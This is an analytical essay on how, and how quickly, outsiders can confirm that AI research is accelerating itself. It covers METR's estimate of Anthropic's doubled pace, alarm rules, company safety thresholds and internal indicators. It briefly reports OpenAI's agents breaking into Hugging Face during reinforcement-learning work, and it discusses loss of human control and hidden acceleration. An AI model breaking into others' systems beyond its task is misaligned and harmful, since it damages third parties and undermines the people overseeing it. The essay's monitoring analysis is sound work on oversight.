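The interval covers chance variation within one analysis of the data, and the choice of analysis matters more. Across METR's alternative versions, the factor ranged from 1.1 to 2.9. According to an 80,000 Hours podcast episode, METR tried other statistical methods, changed the set of benchmarks and left out certain models, and almost every version still gave a factor of around two. But the factor was only 1.4 when METR included models from all developers.

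METR gave two explanations for that lower figure. Anthropic may have been behind its rivals before October 2025 and then caught up, in which case its old pace is a poor baseline and the industry as a whole has sped up less than Anthropic has. Or rivals may tune their models more closely to benchmarks, which would make their past progress look better than it was and mean that 1.4 is too low. Karthik Tadepalli, an economist, checked METR's result against public data, expecting to cast doubt on it, and 80,000 Hours reports that he came away convinced.

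METR's judgement combines the index with interviews, surveys and evidence it could not publish. Most of the project's staff concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models about twice as fast on well-specified tasks as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. They would not have been surprised if the true factor were 1.3 or 3. METR had previously thought a marked acceleration unlikely, because ideas get harder to find and progress depends on growing compute.

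The index covers only tasks that a computer or a marking scheme can grade. METR lists this as a reason its estimate might be too high, since work that is harder to check may not have sped up as much. The index may also miss real gains. METR notes that AI scores in mathematics have not accelerated much, although AI systems have begun to solve problems that mathematicians had failed to solve for decades.

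### What unreleased models did to the estimate

METR could use three models that Anthropic had not released. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* gives their codenames and the dates their training ended: Model 2 in July, Model 3 in August and September, and Model 4 in September and October. With these models included, the estimated speed-up was 1.9. The estimate in the Haiku 5.5 card was lower, at 1.7, because its data lacked the newest models, as Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) explains.

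The difference looks small, but it changes the wait for confirmation a good deal. If a monitoring rule in the running example looked for a speed-up of exactly the true size, the average waits would be these:

| Speed-up | Wait if shocks stay in the level | Wait if all noise is measurement error |
|---|---|---|
| 1.4 | 7 years | 7 months |
| 1.7 | 28 months | 5 months |
| 1.9 | 17 months | 4 months |

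Holding back models also delays outside observers in confirming a speed-up. In October, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote that the company had held Mythos back from February to June, according to Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker*. During those four months, Anthropic could use the model in its own research while most outsiders had no access. At twice the old pace, four months would bring as much progress as eight months did before.

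The delay is much shorter for some models. Dprkay noticed that Model 2 and an early version of Model 3 have the same dates as public models on METR's chart, and guessed that each pair is two versions of one trained model. The scores within a pair differ by 1.6 or 1.7 points, which is three weeks of progress at the current pace. If this guess is right, outsiders fall only slightly behind when a company keeps a variant private, much less than when it holds back a whole new generation.

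### A jump, a steeper line or a late arrival

The philosopher Toby Ord questioned METR's reading of the trend because Mythos came from a much larger training run, which he expects to bring a one-off jump in ability. Allowing for the jump, he found that the line after October 2025 rises only about 1.4 times as fast as before. The 1.4 figure matches METR's figure for all developers only by coincidence. Dprkay's similar fit, with a jump at Mythos and a new slope afterwards, gave 1.63 times the earlier slope. Neither fit supports a jump with no change in slope, the explanation METR argued against.

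The slope is hard to estimate because one year of data contains few models and the jump accounts for part of the rise. The AI safety researcher Buck Shlegeris replied to Ord that the index was never METR's main reason for its conclusion, only the part Anthropic had not redacted. METR said that the redacted evidence made it take the factor of two more seriously. This answers Ord for anyone who trusts METR's judgement, but outsiders cannot check it.

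Nostalgebraist raised a more far-reaching doubt in *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, a thread of LessWrong comments begun in 2024. When the trend is broken down by company, the 2024 speed-up is OpenAI's. Anthropic's progress did not speed up until late 2025, and that change is visible even in the ordinary ECI, which includes no internal models. Each company's slope roughly doubled once, but the industry's has not doubled twice. Nostalgebraist therefore asks why Anthropic's speed-up could not be the same gain from large-scale reinforcement learning, arriving a year later.

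This explanation accounts for much of the pattern: the lower factor for all developers, the straight public trend and the slow start that METR lists among its reservations. If Anthropic gained late from a new training method, its scores should settle on a steeper straight line, as OpenAI's did, whereas a feedback loop should keep the slope rising. METR saw signs that some growth rates had increased further in recent months, and warned that it might be underestimating the acceleration if it gave those signs too little weight. It could not publish enough for anyone else to judge how strong they are.

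### How METR arrived at 80% for AI

METR guessed that AI accounts for most of the current acceleration, perhaps about 80%, but called the figure substantially uncertain. It based the guess partly on ruling out other causes. METR was confident that training compute had not caused the speed-up, because compute had not been growing faster than before. It thought hiring, new data or a research breakthrough might have started the acceleration but could not explain why it had lasted.

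The length of the speed-up doesn't rule out a breakthrough that lets a company train in a new way, because such a breakthrough can raise the pace for years. The gains from reinforcement learning at OpenAI have lasted since 2024, and few people attribute them to AI systems doing research. METR may have had better reasons to rule out a breakthrough, from the data on reinforcement learning that Anthropic showed it.

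The first piece of positive evidence is that the speed-up began around the time Claude became able to write code on its own for hours. Researchers told METR that AI had greatly sped up their areas, for example by letting them try many ideas at once. They also reported early signs of Claude doing research autonomously in several parts of the training process, although most of the gain still came from AI assisting people. By Anthropic's count, Claude did about a quarter of the research work from start to finish in August, under human supervision, compared with almost none earlier in the year.

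In informal Slack polls, employees using the strongest internal model estimated on average that they were about 12 times as productive as they would be without AI, double their estimate with Mythos 5 a few months earlier. METR treated these answers as very weak evidence, because people gave them with little effort and a faster individual doesn't make the whole company equally faster. In the feedback equation, with the estimate of 1.40 for the effect of research labour, doubling the pace of progress takes only about 1.6 times as much labour, and 12 times as much labour would raise the pace about 32-fold. The pace did not rise nearly that much, so either the answers are far too high or something other than labour limits progress.

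The total speed-up that the 80% refers to is also uncertain. If Anthropic is moving at twice its old pace, AI adds 0.8 times the old pace, and without AI the company would be moving at about 1.2 times its old pace. If the true factor is 1.3, AI adds only about a quarter of the old pace, and if it is 3, AI adds 1.6 times the old pace. METR thought that other causes had probably played a large part in late 2025 and that AI's contribution had grown since. The break may therefore have come before the AI-driven acceleration began, and nobody has estimated when that acceleration started.

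METR submitted a full report of about 100 pages, and Anthropic removed more than half of the evidence METR found most informative, including its analysis of possible bottlenecks. METR kept the right to say that Anthropic had redacted material and whether its findings depended on it. METR wrote that much of this evidence had several plausible interpretations, and that both its own researchers and Anthropic's were uncertain about them. It acknowledged that the public had to rely on its judgement more than was ideal. Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, defended the redactions in a post that appears in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). He accepted that they made METR's work harder to check but argued that publishing the causes of the speed-up would be commercially harmful and would help others go faster.

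### After the assessment

McCandlish wrote that many of METR's conclusions matched his own, but that it was hard to say exactly how much AI was speeding up the research. He promised Anthropic's own analysis of its pace "in the coming weeks", but the company had apparently not published it by early December. According to 80,000 Hours, Anthropic did state briefly in a November IPO filing that it had crossed its threshold of two years of progress in one, judging by its current pace and what it expected from its next models.

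Naam did not change his view. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, published on 20 November, he argued that benchmarks exaggerate what AI can do in real work. Data from inside OpenAI and Google showed AI completing much shorter tasks than the benchmarks did, and between June and October the length of task that OpenAI's systems completed 80% of the time grew far more slowly than popular forecasts implied. He used hardly any data from Anthropic, because the company had not released any of comparable detail. His argument is relevant to how much a doubled pace on an index matters in practice, but it does not test whether Anthropic's pace doubled.

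On 30 November, Amodei announced that Anthropic would postpone the start of training for its next base model from November to January, and would wait 14 days before using any new frontier model to develop more capable ones. Tech Trenches objects that nobody outside the company can verify either step. Both steps would also complicate monitoring, because a six-week gap between models lowers measured annual growth even if each model improves on the last by as much as before. An observer reading the chart in spring 2027 could therefore mistake a deliberate pause for the end of the acceleration.

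### The wait, counted from October 2025

The next table shows the number of months from October 2025 to each verdict. The last column gives Anthropic's extra progress by then, in months at the old pace, assuming its pace rose immediately to 1.9 times the old one and stayed there.

| Date | Verdict | Months since the onset | Extra progress by then |
|---|---|---|---|
| February 2026 | Anthropic: risk from automated R&D very low | 4 | 4 months |
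| April 2026 | Commentators: Mythos far above Anthropic's trend, on the industry's | 6 | 5 months |
| August 2026 | Anthropic: faster, but by less than a factor of 2 | 10 | 9 months |
| September 2026 | Anthropic: at least 1.5; Naam: no acceleration | 11 | 10 months |
| November 2026 | METR: about 2 | 13 | 12 months |

Even the last of these is not quite a confirmation as defined here, because METR did not follow a rule with a false alarm rate fixed before the data came in. But it is the first public estimate whose interval excludes an unchanged pace. In the running example, confirming a speed-up of 1.9 would take four months if all the noise were measurement error and 17 months if every shock lasted. The actual delay of 13 months falls within that range, but the comparison is loose because the delay includes eleven weeks of work inside the company and the time Anthropic took to decide to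 invite METR.

An observer at the end of 2025 could have concluded almost nothing about whether progress had sped up. Claude Opus 4.5, released in November, was Anthropic's only new flagship model since the speed-up began in October. In the running example, one record model at 1.9 times the old pace raises the likelihood ratio to about 1.5 on average, or 2.2 if the noise is measurement error, well below the 20 needed for confirmation. The interval around METR's time horizon for Opus 4.5 covered more than a year of progress, while the acceleration could have added less than two months by then. Epoch AI's December search for a bend in the trend could not have placed one in October, because it left out dates after about July 2025.

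Expectations would not have helped either. Ryan Greenblatt, who studies these risks professionally, had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times for 2026 and later said he had been seriously wrong. If he had been right, and if every shock lasted, a monitoring rule in the running example would have needed more than a decade to confirm the speed-up.

At the end of 2025, Anthropic's employees had more evidence of the speed-up than outsiders did. The amount of code merged per engineer had been rising for months, after four flat years, but the company did not publish those figures until June 2026, eight months after the speed-up began.

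## Warning time: whether to wait for statistical confirmation

METR's estimate for Anthropic came 13 months after the speed-up began. A government that acts only on evidence of that quality would have lost all 13. The case against waiting for such evidence has four premises:

1. A test with a known false alarm rate needs months of data after the onset.
2. A self-reinforcing acceleration may not last much longer than the test takes.
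3. An adequate response takes months or years to put in place.
4. Only the trend in capability scores gives any warning.

If all four are true, confirmation comes too late to start a useful response. The central numbers fit this argument. In the running example, confirming a doubling takes 4 to 14 months, depending on the noise. In the feedback model, an observer who has just confirmed the acceleration has roughly four to nine months before the pace becomes infinite. Chan and colleagues write that legal, institutional and physical safeguards can take years to establish.

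### Acting on weak signals

A gradual acceleration produces some evidence long before a test confirms it, so a government could act on early signs instead of waiting. But early signs also appear when nothing has changed. In the running example, three typical gains in a row after the onset raise the probability of a change to only about 16%, and a gradual onset gives even weaker signs.

Stronger data might not settle the matter either. In July 2025, Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology held a workshop on automated AI research. Toner, Beers and colleagues (2026) report in *When AI Builds AI* that participants with strong views fell into two camps. One expected rapid progress towards very advanced systems, and the other expected slower progress that levels off much earlier. Because the camps start from different assumptions about how AI research works, each could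 fit the same new data into its own view. Toner and colleagues conclude that an intelligence explosion may be difficult to detect or rule out in advance.

Statistical confirmation is slow, but a government does not have to wait for it before acting. A probability of 16% can be enough to justify an inexpensive measure.

### Limits that stretch the process

Shortages of computing power or data could slow the loop and leave more time. Chan and colleagues note that the supply of internet text is growing too slowly to support even the current rate of progress past 2028. Companies now rely more on synthetic data, which works well in mathematics and programming, where a computer can check each attempt within seconds. In biology, progress may depend on slower and more expensive real-world feedback.

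Limits of this kind also make the speed-up smaller, so it takes longer to confirm. But on balance, slower loops seem to leave more warning time. With returns to research effort of 1.2 instead of 1.39, the same monitoring rule gives its signal a year before the blow-up instead of about four months before it.

A related objection is that fast progress in software doesn't immediately change the rest of the world. Chan and colleagues acknowledge that AI systems might become superhuman in narrow fields long before they do so generally, and that new technologies still need experiments, supply chains and regulatory approval. How much extra time this gives depends on the field. In cybersecurity, both attacks and defences can move at the speed of AI systems. A new virus spreads by itself, but defending against it requires factories and vaccinations.

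Some forecasters expect very little time. After METR's assessment, Eli Lifland of the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, moved his median date for a superhuman AI researcher from about 2030 to 2027. He worried that humanity might lose control of its future within 3 to 12 months. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz agrees with the direction of this change but warns against overreacting, because past observations are noisy and small differences in how fast an exponential trend steepens can greatly shift the predicted date. He thinks a plan has to work whether or not the decisive events happen in 2027.

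### Preparing before the signal

Governments can do much of the work before they know whether they will need it. Chan and colleagues suggest writing emergency plans, developing tools to verify agreements, and arranging with data centre operators how to pause particular research workloads. Suppose a response takes twelve months, ten of them spent on drafting, testing and negotiation. A government that does that part in advance needs only two months after the signal, which fits within the four to nine months available.

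This is the best reply to the premise about response times, but it abandons the policy of waiting, since somebody has to fund ten months of work without confirmation. Chan and colleagues also conclude that governments must prepare in advance and activate those preparations as evidence emerges.

Companies can respond faster than governments, especially to a concrete event. After OpenAI's agents broke into the AI platform Hugging Face in July 2026, OpenAI paused some reinforcement-learning work while it strengthened its security and monitoring, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI* (2026). OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reports that the effort its researchers documented on safety and alignment grew by 77% between January and September, and that growth picked up after the incident. People could recognise the break-in without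 a significance test, but a faster trend has no single event to mark it, which makes it harder to agree on when to act.

### Shiryaev's rule

In 1963 the mathematician Albert Shiryaev worked out when to raise an alarm if both mistakes have a price. A false alarm costs F. Each observation that passes between the onset and the alarm costs D. The observer also has a prior belief about the onset, for instance that each new record model brings a 2% chance of a change. The aim is to minimise

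expected cost = F · P(false alarm) + D · E(delay)

Shiryaev showed that the best possible rule is to raise the alarm as soon as π, the probability that the change has already happened given all the data so far, reaches a fixed level. That level rises with F/D, so the observer needs to be more certain when false alarms are more harmful relative to delays.

The choice is between stopping now and waiting for one more model. Stopping now has an expected loss of F · (1 − π), because the alarm is false with probability 1 − π. Waiting provides another observation, but its expected loss is D · π, because the delay matters only if the change has happened. When π is low, the extra observation is worth the wait. As π rises, the expected loss from waiting grows and a false alarm becomes less likely, until stopping is the better choice.

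In the running example, π is the filtered probability from Hamilton's regime-switching model. If the chance of a switch is 2% per record model, the best alarm levels are roughly as follows. The delays assume that every gain after the onset is exactly 4 points.

| A false alarm costs as much as | Alarm level | Delay after the onset | False alarms if the pace never changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 months of delay | 15% | 3 models, 5 months | One in 2 years |
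| 12 months of delay | 40% | 6 models, 10 months | One in 8 years |
| 24 months of delay | 70% | 8 models, 13 months | One in 28 years |
| 36 months of delay | 80% | 9 models, 14 months | One in 48 years |

A government could use several rows at once, for different measures. Requiring companies to report more data does little harm if the alarm is false, so it might belong in the top row. At that level, acting on alarms would be the least harmful policy even if up to 85% of them were false. Halting the training of leading models would do much more harm if the alarm were false, so it might belong in the bottom row.

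In Shiryaev's formula, every month of delay adds the same loss. In a self-reinforcing acceleration, later months would probably do more harm than earlier ones, and a response that arrives after the blow-up may be worth nothing. The alarm levels should then be lower than in the table. For preparations that are useful only if finished in time, a simpler rule is to begin when π exceeds the cost of preparing divided by the loss it would prevent. In the running example, π stays at about 3% even during a long quiet period, so if the loss is more than about 33 times the cost, preparing is worthwhile before any faster gain has appeared.

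The prior matters here as much as in regime-switching models. METR's *Forecasting the Impacts of AI R&D Acceleration*, a pilot survey conducted with the Forecasting Research Institute in August 2025, is one source for it. Eight specialists in AI forecasting and ten superforecasters (people with outstanding records in forecasting tournaments) estimated the chance that AI progress would run at three times its old pace for two years before 2029. Their median answers were 20% and 8%, respectively. Spread evenly over the 25 or so record models due in that period, these are chances of about 0.9% and 0.3% per model, while the running example's 2% per model adds up to 40%. The survey asked about a tripling, which is less likely than a doubling, and METR calls the results only suggestive because the sample was so small.

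### Company thresholds that measure the trend

AI companies set alarm levels in their safety policies, and some of these are defined by the rate of AI progress. Anthropic's is two years of progress in one year. Under the October 2024 version of its Responsible Scaling Policy, the company compared progress with the average rate from early 2018 to early 2024, and an acceleration counted whether it was "observed or projected".

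The word "projected" matters a lot, because if Anthropic waited to observe a full year containing two years of progress, it would notice a self-reinforcing acceleration late. The next table applies this reading and similar ones to the feedback model, which starts at full automation and reaches infinity after 16.65 months. Pace here means the speed of software progress relative to its starting speed.

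| Threshold | Reached after | Pace by then | Time left |
|---|---|---|---|
| Current pace has doubled | 8.3 months | 2× | 8.3 months |
| Two years of progress in the past year | 12.9 months | 4.5× | 3.7 months |
| Six years of progress in the past two | 16.3 months | nearly 50× | about 10 days |
| Five times the old pace, held for three months | 16.3 months | 50× | about 10 days |

The six-years-in-two threshold is METR's definition of a tripling for the 2025 survey. METR meant it as a question for forecasters, and it would work poorly as a warning. All these thresholds would leave more time in a loop with delays, which does not blow up.

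Counting projections avoids the wait but makes the result depend on judgement. Anthropic's November statement that it had crossed the threshold relied partly on what it expected from its next models. METR estimated a factor of about two and would not have been surprised by anything from 1.3 to 3, so the true factor could easily lie on either side of the threshold.

More data would not help much when the speed-up is so close to the threshold. In the running example, with lasting shocks, distinguishing a speed-up of 1.9 from one of 2.0 would take about 600 record models, or 80 years. A company that acts at 2.0 but not at 1.9 is basing its decision on a difference it can't measure.

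The result also depends on the baseline. Epoch AI's trend for the ECI rises 1.9 times as fast after the spring of 2024 as before. Measured against the earlier years, the industry's present pace would therefore already be close to Anthropic's threshold, although the 2024 policy measured progress in effective training compute, for which the factor may differ. METR's baseline starts in March 2024, so its factor of two is in addition to the 2024 speed-up.

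The April 2025 version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework has two levels for AI self-improvement. A model reaches High if it helps as much as giving every OpenAI researcher a very capable mid-career engineer as an assistant, compared with how they worked in 2024. It reaches Critical if it meets either a leading or a lagging indicator. The leading indicator is that the model can act as a superhuman research scientist. The lagging indicator is that it produces an improvement of a whole model generation in a fifth of the time this took in 2024, "sustainably for several months".

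Requiring a sustained effect screens out one-off jumps like the one from o1, much as the minimum duration does in tests for financial bubbles, but it adds the wait shown in the last row of the table. If the pace at the start of the loop were already twice that of 2024, OpenAI would reach five times the 2024 pace after ten months, and three months of waiting would still leave more than three and a half months. The alternative route to Critical avoids the wait because it depends on what a model can do, which a company can test on the day training ends.

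The High rating also describes a model's ability, not the trend. OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026), dated 17 November, has a section on the evaluations behind this rating. Mowshowitz (2026), in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, quotes the result that GPT-6.2 Astra is OpenAI's "first externally released model to meet the High threshold for AI Self-Improvement" and that the smaller GPT-6.2 Sol does not reach it. The card doesn't claim that OpenAI's progress has sped up by any particular factor.

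OpenAI's researchers seem to agree with the rating. In an internal poll, 27 of 28 preferred working with the newest internal model to having a mid-career engineer plus a model from 2024, according to Infobae's *OpenAI reveló que sus agentes de inteligencia artificial ya completan casi la mitad de las tareas* (2026). The poll question closely matches the definition of High. But the poll measured preferences, and people have often overestimated how much AI tools speed up their work.

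### Indicators that could move before the trend

The fourth premise, that only the trend gives warning, is the weakest. Research has to speed up before the models it produces can improve faster, so signs of acceleration should appear inside companies first. Those signs also supply much more data, because a company's researchers hand tasks to AI agents every day, while record-setting models appear about seven times a year.

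OpenAI estimates that the share of two-to-four-hour research tasks its agents completed on their own rose from 23% to 46% between March and October 2026. Even with only a hundred tasks at each date, that change would be about three and a half standard errors. Capability scores would need many months to give comparable evidence of a doubling.

But researchers choose which tasks to hand over, and OpenAI warned that part of the improvement may reflect a change in those choices, Infobae reports. Success rates ranged from 79% for monitoring training runs to 25% for writing code for the systems that run finished models, so the average can rise because researchers hand over more of the easy tasks.

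In *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (March 2026), Chan, Padarath and colleagues proposed 14 measures covering automation, the pace of progress and human oversight. They argue that existing data consist mainly of benchmarks, which concentrate on programming and may not reflect real research. They treat evaluations of research ability as leading indicators of whether automation is possible, and use other measures to find out how far it has gone. No single measure tracks automation perfectly, so they recommend reading several together. The table lists some of their measures and adds ways each could go wrong.

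| Indicator | What it could show early | How it can mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Tests of AI research ability | Models can do a new kind of research task | Tests saturate, and real projects have frictions that tests leave out |
| Trials comparing people with and without AI | A real gain in research output | Trials take a lot of effort, and models may change before they end |
| Staff surveys | Gains that researchers notice in daily work | People misjudge their own speed, and one faster person may only move the bottleneck |
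| How researchers spend their time | A shift from writing code to checking it | Checking can also grow because AI systems make more mistakes |
| Share of research spending that goes to computing | Machines replacing research staff | The share also rises when a company simply buys more chips |
| Number of researchers | Steady progress with fewer people | Hiring also follows budgets and competition for staff |
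| AI systems' permissions and role in major decisions | People leaving the research loop | Written rules may differ from practice |

The last row is relevant to risk as well as speed. Chan, Padarath and colleagues point out that if AI systems make more high-stakes decisions while defects in their work increase, the combination could be a serious concern even if neither change is alarming alone.

Use of AI agents is the easiest thing to count but one of the hardest to interpret. Help Net Security reports that by mid-August the median OpenAI researcher who used coding agents was using just over $600 of computing a day at list prices. OpenAI puts the median researcher's use in October at $2,400 a day. A fourfold rise in about two months is far steeper than any capability trend, but it would also occur if researchers let agents try many more ideas that fail.

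OpenAI also asked its researchers what they would give up to keep their best coding agents for three months. The median answer was 40% of the team's headcount. Taken literally, this would mean that the agents multiply the team's labour by about 1.7, which would double the pace of progress if the exponent in the feedback equation is 1.40. But the question was hypothetical, and the exponent is uncertain.

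Who comes up with the ideas may be a better warning sign than how much code the agents write. For GPT-6 Astra, released in September, researchers working on the main training run credited all the central ideas to people, Infobae reports. For GPT-6.2 Astra, two months later, some described developing ideas in conversation with Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. One said his main idea worked well only after Codex suggested a change. Researchers on later training stages and safety monitoring attributed every idea they named to people. A loop that runs without people needs AI systems that can find and choose good ideas, so a change in these answers would be early evidence of such a loop, though it would depend on researchers' memories of who thought of what.

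The researchers' own milestones are vaguer. In August and September 2025, Field, Douglas and Krueger (2026) interviewed 25 of the 182 researchers they had invited for *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions*. Many described three stages. AI tools first speed up people's work, then AI systems carry out parts of a project under human direction, and finally they run whole research cycles. The stages are easy to tell apart in principle, but a reported speed-up does not reveal which one a company has reached. One participant expected a fivefold gain in coding speed from the first stage and a three- to fivefold gain from the second.

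Four participants suggested tracking the length of task that AI systems can complete as it grows from one or two hours to more than 40. That is a clear milestone, and METR already measures something close to it. But from May to November 2026, METR considered its measurements unreliable above 16 hours, so a model could have passed 40 hours during those months without the published figures showing it.

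The METR survey gives a rough measure of how much evidence such a milestone provides. When the superforecasters assumed that AI systems would outperform people on open-ended research projects lasting a month, their median chance of a tripling rose from 8% to 18%. That is a likelihood ratio of about 2.5, or as much evidence as nearly two record models provide in the running example. The AI specialists' median rose only from 20% to 20.5%, so the milestone gave them almost no evidence. Both groups expected to learn little from AI systems mastering day-long tasks, because many already thought this would happen by 2027.

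Outsiders see these indicators only if companies publish them. Toner and colleagues found that information about automated research depends almost entirely on patchy, voluntary releases. They thought an enormous acceleration could happen in secret, with few visible effects until the resulting systems start operating outside the company. Of the 25 researchers Field and colleagues interviewed, 17 expected companies or governments to increasingly reserve systems with advanced research abilities for their own use. Chan, Padarath and colleagues suggest confidential reporting to governments for sensitive measures such as the share of spending that goes to computing, possibly with only industry-wide totals made public. Those totals would protect commercial secrets but could hide an acceleration at one company, as the combined trend of all developers partly hid Anthropic's.
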